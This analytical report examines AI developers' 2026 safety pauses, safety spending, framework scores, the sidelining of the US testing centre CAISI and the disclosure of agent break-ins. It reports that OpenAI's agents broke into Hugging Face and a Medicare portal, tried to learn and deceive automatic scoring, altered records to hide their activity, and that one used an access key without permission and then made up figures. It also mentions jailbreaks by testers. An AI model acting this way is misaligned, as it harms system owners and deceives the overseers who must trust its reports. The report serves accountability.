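Eleven days after the listing, Amodei published a second essay on pacing. Anthropic had postponed its next frontier model's pre-training, the first long stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. One hundred employees is about 2% of the roughly 5,300 the company had in September, though probably a larger share of those who build models.

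Amodei also said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Scripps News describes a pause in releasing new advanced models, while Mathur and KTVU describe only a delay in training. Delaying training would normally delay the release as well.

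This sequence fits the shortage view fairly well, since Anthropic raised a record sum and then slowed down. But Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay over security concerns in its October prospectus, before it had sold any shares. If this was the same delay, which is unclear, the new money can't have been the reason.

The delay also fits the rivalry view. In late October, Mowshowitz judged in thezvi that Anthropic had "the clearly best offering" at the time, so it had some room to wait. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

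Mowshowitz had also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests he was too pessimistic, unless it had decided it could wait that long without falling behind competitors. The company still argues that a larger slowdown needs industry-wide rules.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have expected worse news, and one day's trading isn't enough to tell which.

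A longer delay while a rival is ahead will be a harder test. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, legal experts said the demands of being a public company could cloud such decisions. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, like Mowshowitz, thought the founders and employees could ally against the trust, for example in a dispute over a couple of months of extra tests. Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, so many of them would lose money if the share price fell.

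Anthropic's audience also included the AI safety movement. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported two days before the essay that the company was losing allies there. Announcing a delay could help win them back or persuade researchers to stay. Amodei's stated reason could equally be the real one, since a company can also benefit from something it does for a good reason.

### Why the 2026 pauses reveal little about money

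Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents in which its agents gained access they shouldn't have had. Anthropic's summer measures followed the discovery that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems, and Meta's delay followed Muse's attack. After each incident, the company had a fault to repair, possible lawsuits to consider, and customers and regulators watching, so it might have paused whatever its finances.

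Suppose a developer with a long runway pauses for three weeks after an incident. The pause alone doesn't show what the developer would have done without the incident, or with only six months of money left. To estimate the effect of finances, researchers would need to compare it with the response to a similar incident at a developer with less money. If that developer paused for one week, the two-week difference might be due to money.

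OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to such a comparison, because OpenAI's losses were far larger. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, while Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The shortage view would predict shorter pauses at OpenAI. But OpenAI's 11-day pause in September stopped nearly all training of its most capable models, whereas Anthropic's pause in the summer stopped only some kinds of training, so the shorter pause may have cost more.

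The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November delay are more informative. OpenAI acted on the results of internal tests, and Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted his company's decision. But both companies were reacting to a year of bad publicity, in which politicians, customers and their own researchers had become much more worried about AI. The other decisions in the table, made between 2024 and early 2026, before the hacking incidents, mostly weakened safety work even as the companies grew richer. This pattern is the best evidence in the record for the rivalry view, though it rests on a handful of decisions at two companies.

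### What developers spend on safety

A developer's safety budget would be a more direct measure, but few figures exist. The best-known one comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reports that 6% of the company's research computing went to safety work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the figure covers a sample week from 13 to 20 July and includes alignment research, safety evaluations and interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

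Anthropic also reported that safety projects received 12% of the research computing that AI agents directed. The 6% figure is safety's share of all research computing, so the two figures don't form a range, as Ghaffary presented them. Tom's Hardware reported that research and internal use took about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. If that week was typical, safety received about 4% of all the company's computing.

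Anthropic considers its estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A researcher might spend a month thinking about how a model could deceive its testers and use hardly any chips, while training a large model takes enormous numbers of them. A low share of computing for safety research therefore doesn't by itself prove that a developer is neglecting it.

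A single week of data also can't show whether safety's share of computing rises when money arrives or falls when a rival gets ahead. The week ended before Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins and moved more staff to safety, so the share may well have grown since. Anthropic said it would expect its measurements to change if developers coordinated on slowing down. If that includes the safety share, the company is conceding that its rivals affect how it divides its computing.

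Anthropic's draft prospectus did not say how many dollars it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published even a comparable figure for the share of their computing used for safety research. Anthropic has suggested that other developers regularly publish similar measurements. Without agreed definitions, though, one company could count a routine quality check as safety work while another left it out.

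Outsiders can count published research to estimate how much a developer spends on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post covering three companies, found that safety's share of Anthropic's output had clearly fallen and suggested that the company's reputation as the safety-focused developer mostly dated from 2023. The share may have fallen only because Anthropic's product teams had begun to publish more. The method also counts a short product post the same as a major research paper, so it is weak evidence about budgets.

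### Do richer developers have better frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, such as whether the developer defines the maximum risk it will accept. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. A firm commitment such as "we will pause" scores higher than a vague one such as "we may consider pausing".

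The criteria fall into four areas that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. Within each area, more important criteria carry more weight. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four areas, for an overall score of 34%. The standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores were likely. A framework that combined the best parts of all twelve frameworks would score only 54%.

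| Source of money | Developers and overall scores |
|---|---|
| Large profitable company | Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, Nvidia 16%, Naver 10% |
| Tens of billions from outside investors | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, xAI 16% |
| Smaller sums from outside investors | Magic 11%, Cohere 8% |
| Investors linked to the Abu Dhabi government | G42 24% |

Richer companies tended to score higher only if the smallest companies are included. Magic and Cohere, two small start-ups, scored poorly, but the five richest companies scored only 16% to 21%, well behind two developers that were still losing money. If we rank the twelve companies by rough market value in late 2025, with a guess for G42, the correlation between value and score is about 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no link. With so few companies, that could easily be chance. Without the three smallest, Naver,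 Cohere and Magic, the correlation turns negative.

Six developers that had promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul AI summit had not published one: Mistral, Inflection, Minimax, 01.AI, Zhipu and a research institute in Abu Dhabi. Most of them were much poorer than Google or OpenAI, so giving them scores of zero would strengthen the link between wealth and scores. This suggests that very small budgets limit what developers write down, perhaps because nobody has time to write it, but that above a certain budget more money makes little difference.

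The rich companies scored particularly badly on defining who is responsible for safety decisions. Google DeepMind scored 12% in that area and Meta 15%, compared with 49% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues argue that independent oversight helps prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer's role in detail. Neither measure would cost much for a company the size of Google, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

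The scores measure written commitments, and a developer may do more or less than it commits to. xAI promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a system card. Other rankings that include research and system cards put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did the research, had also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third.

Anthropic's score is also based on the May 2025 version of its framework, which still contained the pledge to pause. Anthropic led OpenAI by one point, so it might not have ranked first if the February 2026 version had been scored instead.

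## What happens when public and independent testers lose money or standing

Even when a developer's framework promises careful testing, outsiders need someone to check whether the models it sells are safe. In the US, the main public body that does this is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Like the developers, it depends on money and political goodwill, and in 2026 it lost much of that goodwill. The loss made models more dangerous if developers take fewer precautions when checks weaken. If developers carried on as before, it mainly hurt outsiders, who now learn less about the models they use.

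### How CAISI went quiet

CAISI received $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At full delivery, Anthropic's computing from SpaceXAI costs that much about every two and a half hours.

The centre's relations with the White House were a bigger problem. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times that relies largely on unnamed sources. Some people may also have objected because Burns would have been responsible for testing his former employer's models.

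In May an announcement that CAISI would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from CAISI's website without explanation. Unnamed people told the *Journal* that the White House had ordered its removal. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The following week the *Journal* reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources for this instruction, but CAISI did stop publishing the assessments.

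Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to reporters (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). The director of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting head. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

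The same month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An unnamed Commerce Department official said Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help run the centre. On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources, two unnamed former officials, may have been describing the same arrangement.

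Some public work continued. In July NIST launched a separate platform for grading AI models in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the AI company Scale published a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the centre. Others can use a benchmark to test a model, but they can't learn from it what the government found in its own tests.

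### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work with far more money. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The £66 million was about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, based on Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which equates £120 million with $161 million.

Press accounts differ on how large the gap is. The Associated Press gives CAISI's budget as about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. They are probably using different budget figures. In 2025 the UK government set aside £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the wider AI settlement runs for four years from 2026–27. Spread over those four years, the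 institute's money comes to £60 million a year, or about $80 million, which is eight times CAISI's regular budget of $10 million. Transformer counts CAISI's funding as $15 million because the centre is also getting a $10 million loan over two years from a federal technology fund. On the official figures, the British institute has nearly nine times CAISI's regular budget, or six times its budget with the loan.

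| | CAISI/CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10m, or about $15m with the loan | £66m (about $89m) |
| Staff | Perhaps 30 | More than 100 technical staff |
| Public reports on models | Halted in June 2026 | Publishes some findings, keeps many private |
| Findings credited in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

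The estimate of 30 staff relies on Transformer's claim that the British institute has more than three times as many people. The row on system cards also comes from Transformer. It doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing, since the centre may have reported flaws in confidence or asked developers not to name it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had repaired security flaws that CAISI found in its ChatGPT agent.

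The gap is likely to widen. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which gives no period for the spending. Spread over four years, the money would raise the institute's budget to about $129 million a year.

In June the US House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI's role into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, less than a quarter of what the British institute gets now. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources also attribute the lower figure to a House rule that currently limits such a bill to $20 million.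 Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to approve the money separately.

The British institute's funding pays for people who can attack a model as a criminal might. They got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. Xander Davies, who leads these attacks, said developers try to fix the problems and report back. His account suggests private testing can improve a model, though he has an interest in thinking so and doesn't say how often the fixes work.

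Even a well-funded institute can't force a developer to fix anything. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament in May that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. She asked whether voluntary testing was still enough. The institute concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, so it might not have looked for this problem, and it couldn't have blocked the release even if it had found the problem.

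### Why developers may want a strong tester

Some developers have asked governments to spend more on testing them. In June OpenAI published policy proposals that would give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. In Britain the trade body techUK had asked for more money for AISI before the October budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase "a welcome win".

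A developer gets free advice from people who are good at breaking models. It may also hope that a technical body will make the government more predictable. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed that the administration could act with little regard to CAISI's test results. Five Democratic senators complained to the administration in August that this "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" might push customers towards Chinese models. Most developers would probably rather have engineers examine a model first than leave the decision to the president's political advisers.

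A careful developer also has a competitive reason to support public testing. If a public body asks every developer to do the same tests, they delay the careful developer's rivals too, or at least those that take part.

OpenAI's support may also have been tactical. CAISI can't block a release, so a developer risks little by supporting it and might reduce demand for a regulator that could. A broader bill drafted by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million for CAISI, but it would also override some state AI laws, a step many Democrats opposed. A developer might gladly accept better testing in exchange for fewer state rules.

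Close relationships with developers can also make a tester less independent. A new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, separate from AISI, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its managers might hesitate to criticise companies that provide so much of what they use. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest after he joined the institute.

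### Delay and political control

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has warned that overzealous testing could slow model releases and hinder innovation, whichever body runs it. The cost could be significant, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, and a 30-day wait takes up about a sixth of that time.

Trump's order sets an upper limit of 30 days, and the government can test a model while the developer finishes its own checks. UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model. A tester with more staff and computing power can usually finish sooner, so a larger budget would partly address Sacks's worry about delays. A tester with $10 million and no permanent director is more likely to cause delays.

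Supporters of the move towards the White House argue that it could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. An unnamed White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. That is plausible, because CAISI had expertise in June but little influence. By early November, however, its allocation was still $10 million.

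Critics fear that White House officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry or the president. No altered test result has become public so far, but one would be hard to detect because the White House has kept the new testing framework largely secret. In the autumn it refused to give a nonprofit key documents about the framework, despite an agreement they had reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

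The British example suggests that a tester can be close to political leaders without being silenced. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, yet the institute still publishes research. It may matter more whether the politicians who can see the findings also decide which of them the public can read.

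### Evaluators that developers invite in

Private evaluators could do some of this work, but they usually need a developer's permission to test a model before release. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit that access or skip the evaluation. They sometimes have a good reason, as Anthropic did when it halted outside cyber tests after Claude's break-ins, but the developer still decides when outside testing resumes.

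A firm that earns fees from developers might also soften its report to keep a client. METR relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. That removes this pressure but leaves METR dependent on donors' priorities, and it still needs developers to give it access to their models.

In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. These evaluators could examine a model during training and read the records of its internal tests. That would be a real gain, because even UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained. But evaluators would have less independence than an inspector if they needed the company's approval to publish or if the company could send them away during a dispute.

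Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asks what role government testing would have if developers hired their own evaluators. One answer is that a public body can put every developer's model through the same test, while an evaluator inside Anthropic can't tell whether OpenAI's model is safer. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted would combine the two by requiring leading developers to have an auditor licensed by CAISI, though they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Trahan is now reworking another bill to require audits when AI systems help build new models, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

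### University researchers

Academics can test a model without an invitation once it is on sale. Researchers in Italy, for example, used poetry to trick a model into giving bomb-related instructions. Universities also develop testing methods. Sayash Kapoor, who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, points out that older tests of an AI agent booking a flight would check only whether it booked the right one. Testers have to examine every step to find out whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way.

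Grant cuts would therefore mostly reduce the number of flaws that outsiders find after release and slow the development of better tests. They would have little direct effect on testing before release, because few academics have the access to do it. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand research grants, but the cuts fell most heavily on science education, so they are weak evidence of what has happened to AI safety research.

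Public testing bodies also fund university research, so cuts to their budgets can reduce that research too. The UK AI Security Institute says its Alignment Project funds 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended, with a total of £27 million. That averages about £450,000 per project, enough to employ a couple of researchers for a few years. If a government withdrew its funding, grants from AI developers could replace some of it, but a researcher who hopes for another grant may be reluctant to embarrass the company that paid for the last one.

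### Tests, reports and repairs

CAISI publishes less than it did, but there is no good evidence that it tests fewer models. Unnamed people told the *Journal* in June and Transformer in July that its internal testing continued. Both articles came before the plan to move senior staff, and the centre's flat budget may mean that it now examines each model less thoroughly. But Trump's order may have brought it more models to test. Outsiders can't count the tests because CAISI's reports have stopped.

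Now that those reports have ended, a hospital choosing between two models can't read the government's assessment of either, and academics can't check the government's methods. Congress also has less information when it decides how much money the centre needs.

Secrecy can be justified, because a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards would help attackers. UK AISI keeps much of its work private too. When the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office removed its annual reports from public view in 2026, an official similarly said that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of the military's weaknesses, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics were suspicious because the office had already lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. A short CAISI summary of which models had serious flaws,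 and whether the developer had repaired them, would reveal much less to attackers than a full report.

It is not known whether developers now repair fewer faults. Suppose CAISI tells a company privately that its model can break into other firms' servers, and the repair would take a month. A company that wants a safe model will probably make the repair anyway, but one mainly worried about losing customers to a rival might wait unless it expects the finding to become public. So publication should matter most for less careful developers.

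Publishing results can also reduce testing, because developers submit their models voluntarily and may refuse if they expect an embarrassing report. Some may cooperate more readily with a tester that keeps its findings confidential, so the June halt could have increased the number of models CAISI tests. That would be a benefit only if the developers acted on CAISI's findings.

The developers' pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 came after CAISI's reports had stopped, so they did not depend on those reports. But most of the pauses followed break-ins, so they are little evidence of whether a developer would pause over an ordinary flaw that only a government tester had noticed.

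### Comparing tested and untested models

A researcher could group releases by whether both institutes, only one or neither tested them, then count the serious flaws that outsiders found in each model in the three months after its release. But the institutes probably choose the most capable models to test, and these attract more users and more attackers. Tested models could therefore have more known flaws even if testing made each of them safer.

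Randomly choosing which minor updates to test would largely solve this. Suppose an institute can examine only 20 of the 40 minor updates released in a year and picks the 20 at random. If outsiders later find an average of six serious flaws per untested update and four per tested one, testing has probably removed about a third of the flaws that would otherwise have reached customers. The institute would still examine every major new model. If CAISSI and UK AISI each did this, researchers could also see whether the better-funded institute removed more flaws.

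UK AISI continued publishing after June 2026 and CAISI did not, so researchers could estimate the effect of publication by comparing how long developers took to repair the faults each institute reported before and after that month. If the average repair time rose from 20 days to 34 for CAISI's faults but only from 20 to 24 for AISI's, the extra ten days might be due to the loss of publicity. They might also be due to Fall's departure in July or to a change in the kind of fault CAISI was finding, so researchers would have to compare faults of similar difficulty.

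Both comparisons require a list of which models each institute tested, what flaws it found and when the developer fixed them. The institutes could share that list with researchers in confidence, without publishing instructions for an attack. Democrats, who take control of the US Congress in January, could also demand it.

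## What developers disclosed, to whom and how fast

With CAISI's reports halted, Americans who want to know about an AI model's faults depend more on what its developer discloses. When AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the agents' developer usually held the only full record of what the agents had done, and the system's owner might not have noticed anything.

### Five cases and their dates

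| Case (all dates 2026) | Break-in | Developer knew | Developer told those affected | Public learned | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
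| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unclear | Date unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google and three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Google |
| Meta and another company | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | By mid-September | Apparently Meta |

Most of the Hugging Face dates come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The dates for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which summarises almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The dates for Google and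 Meta are approximate.

At both Anthropic and Google, at least about three months passed between the first break-in and the company's public statement. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened. These gaps may include time before a company discovered the incident, so they don't show how long each company knew before disclosing it.

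### Slow detection and slow reporting

OpenAI missed several warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Its agents began communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. The company concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19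 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were the attackers.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the start of the attack. For about nine of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agents had done. In the Medicare case, it knew for much longer before disclosing what had happened.

| | Time before OpenAI knew | Time between knowing and telling the owner | Total |
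|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | About 1 day | About 10 days |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |

The Medicare total is 84 days, counting from 18 June in US time to 10 September in Australian time, when OpenAI's email arrived. It is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time. The split is approximate because the documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and the team may have known earlier.

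Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Nothing made public so far shows that OpenAI meant to hide the breach. Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. But for at least 29 days OpenAI knew, while the government did not, of a weakness in a government system that somebody else could have exploited.

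OpenAI may also have had a backlog. It found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs, and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The review was costing more than $500,000 a day and used about 7,000 specialised chips. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, which may be because Anthropic's agents behaved better or because OpenAI searched more thoroughly.

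### Did outside exposure speed things up?

OpenAI told Hugging Face of its role about a day after discovering it. By then Hugging Face had published its account and asked the authorities to find the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia was looking for one. We would expect this difference if companies report faster when someone else is likely to expose them.

Two cases can't establish that, and the Hugging Face attack was much more serious than the Medicare incident. About 700 agents took part in the attack and compromised part of Hugging Face's platform. Services Australia initially rated the Medicare incident as low in impact, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records. A company might respond faster to a more serious attack even if nobody else knew about it.

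Outside pressure also affected how much OpenAI explained. Its first statement didn't give the date of the attack, and Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail. Four days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had also accessed four accounts on other companies' services during the incident. It said it was notifying the owners of affected services directly.

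In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that reviewed the incident, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers by the time of the attack and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. This correction appeared on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's statement. The difference matters to other developers because a company that thinks its agents are only looking for answers will guard the answers and may leave its scoring system exposed.

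The two groups could correct OpenAI because it gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including their written reasoning. It asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, so they could not give an independent account of the missed warnings in May. OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Forlini found it less technical than Hugging Face's report, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

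Some critics objected to how OpenAI described the attack. One of them, Klingebiel, told Straight Arrow News (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that by saying its models "went rogue", the company blamed the model instead of admitting that it had mishandled an experiment. That criticism is partly fair. OpenAI's first statement did announce stricter controls, but its opening description emphasised how capable the models were. The later report was more direct about weak monitoring.

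### Telling the owner and telling the public

The Australian documents also show that OpenAI's email reporting the breach reached a public address for security tips at 2:42 in the morning, and that staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it four days later.

If OpenAI had written on 12 August and Services Australia had responded as quickly as it later did, the portal would have gone offline 29 days sooner. A phone call to a senior official might have saved another day or two. Kwon promised that in future OpenAI would notify the affected parties immediately and make sure the right parts of a government knew.

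The public had to wait longer, partly because the government wanted to control the announcement. On 18 September an official at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without "mutual agreement". Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI would go public first, since it had just released reports on six other incidents. Later that month Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, revealed the breach and criticised OpenAI for taking so long to tell his government.

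A short delay before public disclosure can be sensible, because announcing a weakness before the owner has fixed it may attract attackers. When OpenAI published its six reports on 16 September, the portal had been offline for less than two days. This does not justify a delay in telling the owner, who is able to fix the weakness.

### OpenAI's rules for publishing incidents

The six reports came with a new policy, set out in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company uses "misalignment" for behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then investigate it and decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI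 model behaviour*.

Those targets are much faster than OpenAI's earlier practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered most of the six incidents. OpenAI published the most recent one 38 days after discovering it, and another after 114 days. In the latter, a model answering a question about a Californian county used somebody's access key without permission, then made up the figures it couldn't find.

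But complex cases have no deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone into that category, which is meant particularly for incidents involving outsiders. The Medicare breach would probably have gone there too. So the policy sets firm targets for disclosing a fabricated answer but none for a break-in, where a few days matter much more to the victim. A better rule would set separate deadlines for telling the affected system's owner and telling the public.

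OpenAI says the policy is meant to help create industry standards, while Financial Express describes it as preparation for the company's delayed stock-market listing. Both explanations could be right. The policy also followed weeks of criticism over late disclosure, so it isn't clear that investors had much influence on it.

### What the law required

Developers must report serious AI incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York (The New Republic, 2026). Both states' laws, like the EU's, cover a narrower set of events than one might expect from the break-ins of 2026.

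| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen model files or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
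| New York's RAISE Act, in full effect from January 2027 | Similar serious safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

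Illinois may soon add another reporting duty through its SB 315.

SB 53 probably didn't cover the Medicare breach, since nobody died or was injured and the agent obtained statistics. It more plausibly covered the Hugging Face case, because the agents tried to hide their activity, including by altering records of what they had done, which could count as deceiving their developer. But California requires developers to report deception only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute whether the second condition was met.

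If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, California's would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email, and New York's by 15 August. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI found the incident, and a deadline that starts on discovery can even benefit a developer that doesn't look very hard for incidents.

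The reports also go to the authorities, and none of these laws requires a developer to notify the owner of the system its agent entered. California keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Officials can use the reports to spot patterns or warn people, but a company choosing an AI model will learn little from them.

Of the three penalties, only the European one is big enough to affect a large developer's decisions about money, though a state prosecution could still harm its reputation. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Its revenue for the year to September was $35 billion, according to figures from the prospectus in thezvi, so a European penalty of 3% would be just over $1 billion.

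Australia is considering a mandatory reporting system for security incidents involving AI, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Such a law would have helped in the Medicare case only if it covered unauthorised entry that causes no known injury and required notice to the owner of the system entered.

### What Anthropic told investors

Investors can sue a company whose prospectus misstates or omits an important risk, which gives them a separate legal route to information. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, though Reuters had seen a confidential draft in September. Some of the best-known quotations come from that draft, which Anthropic was still free to change.

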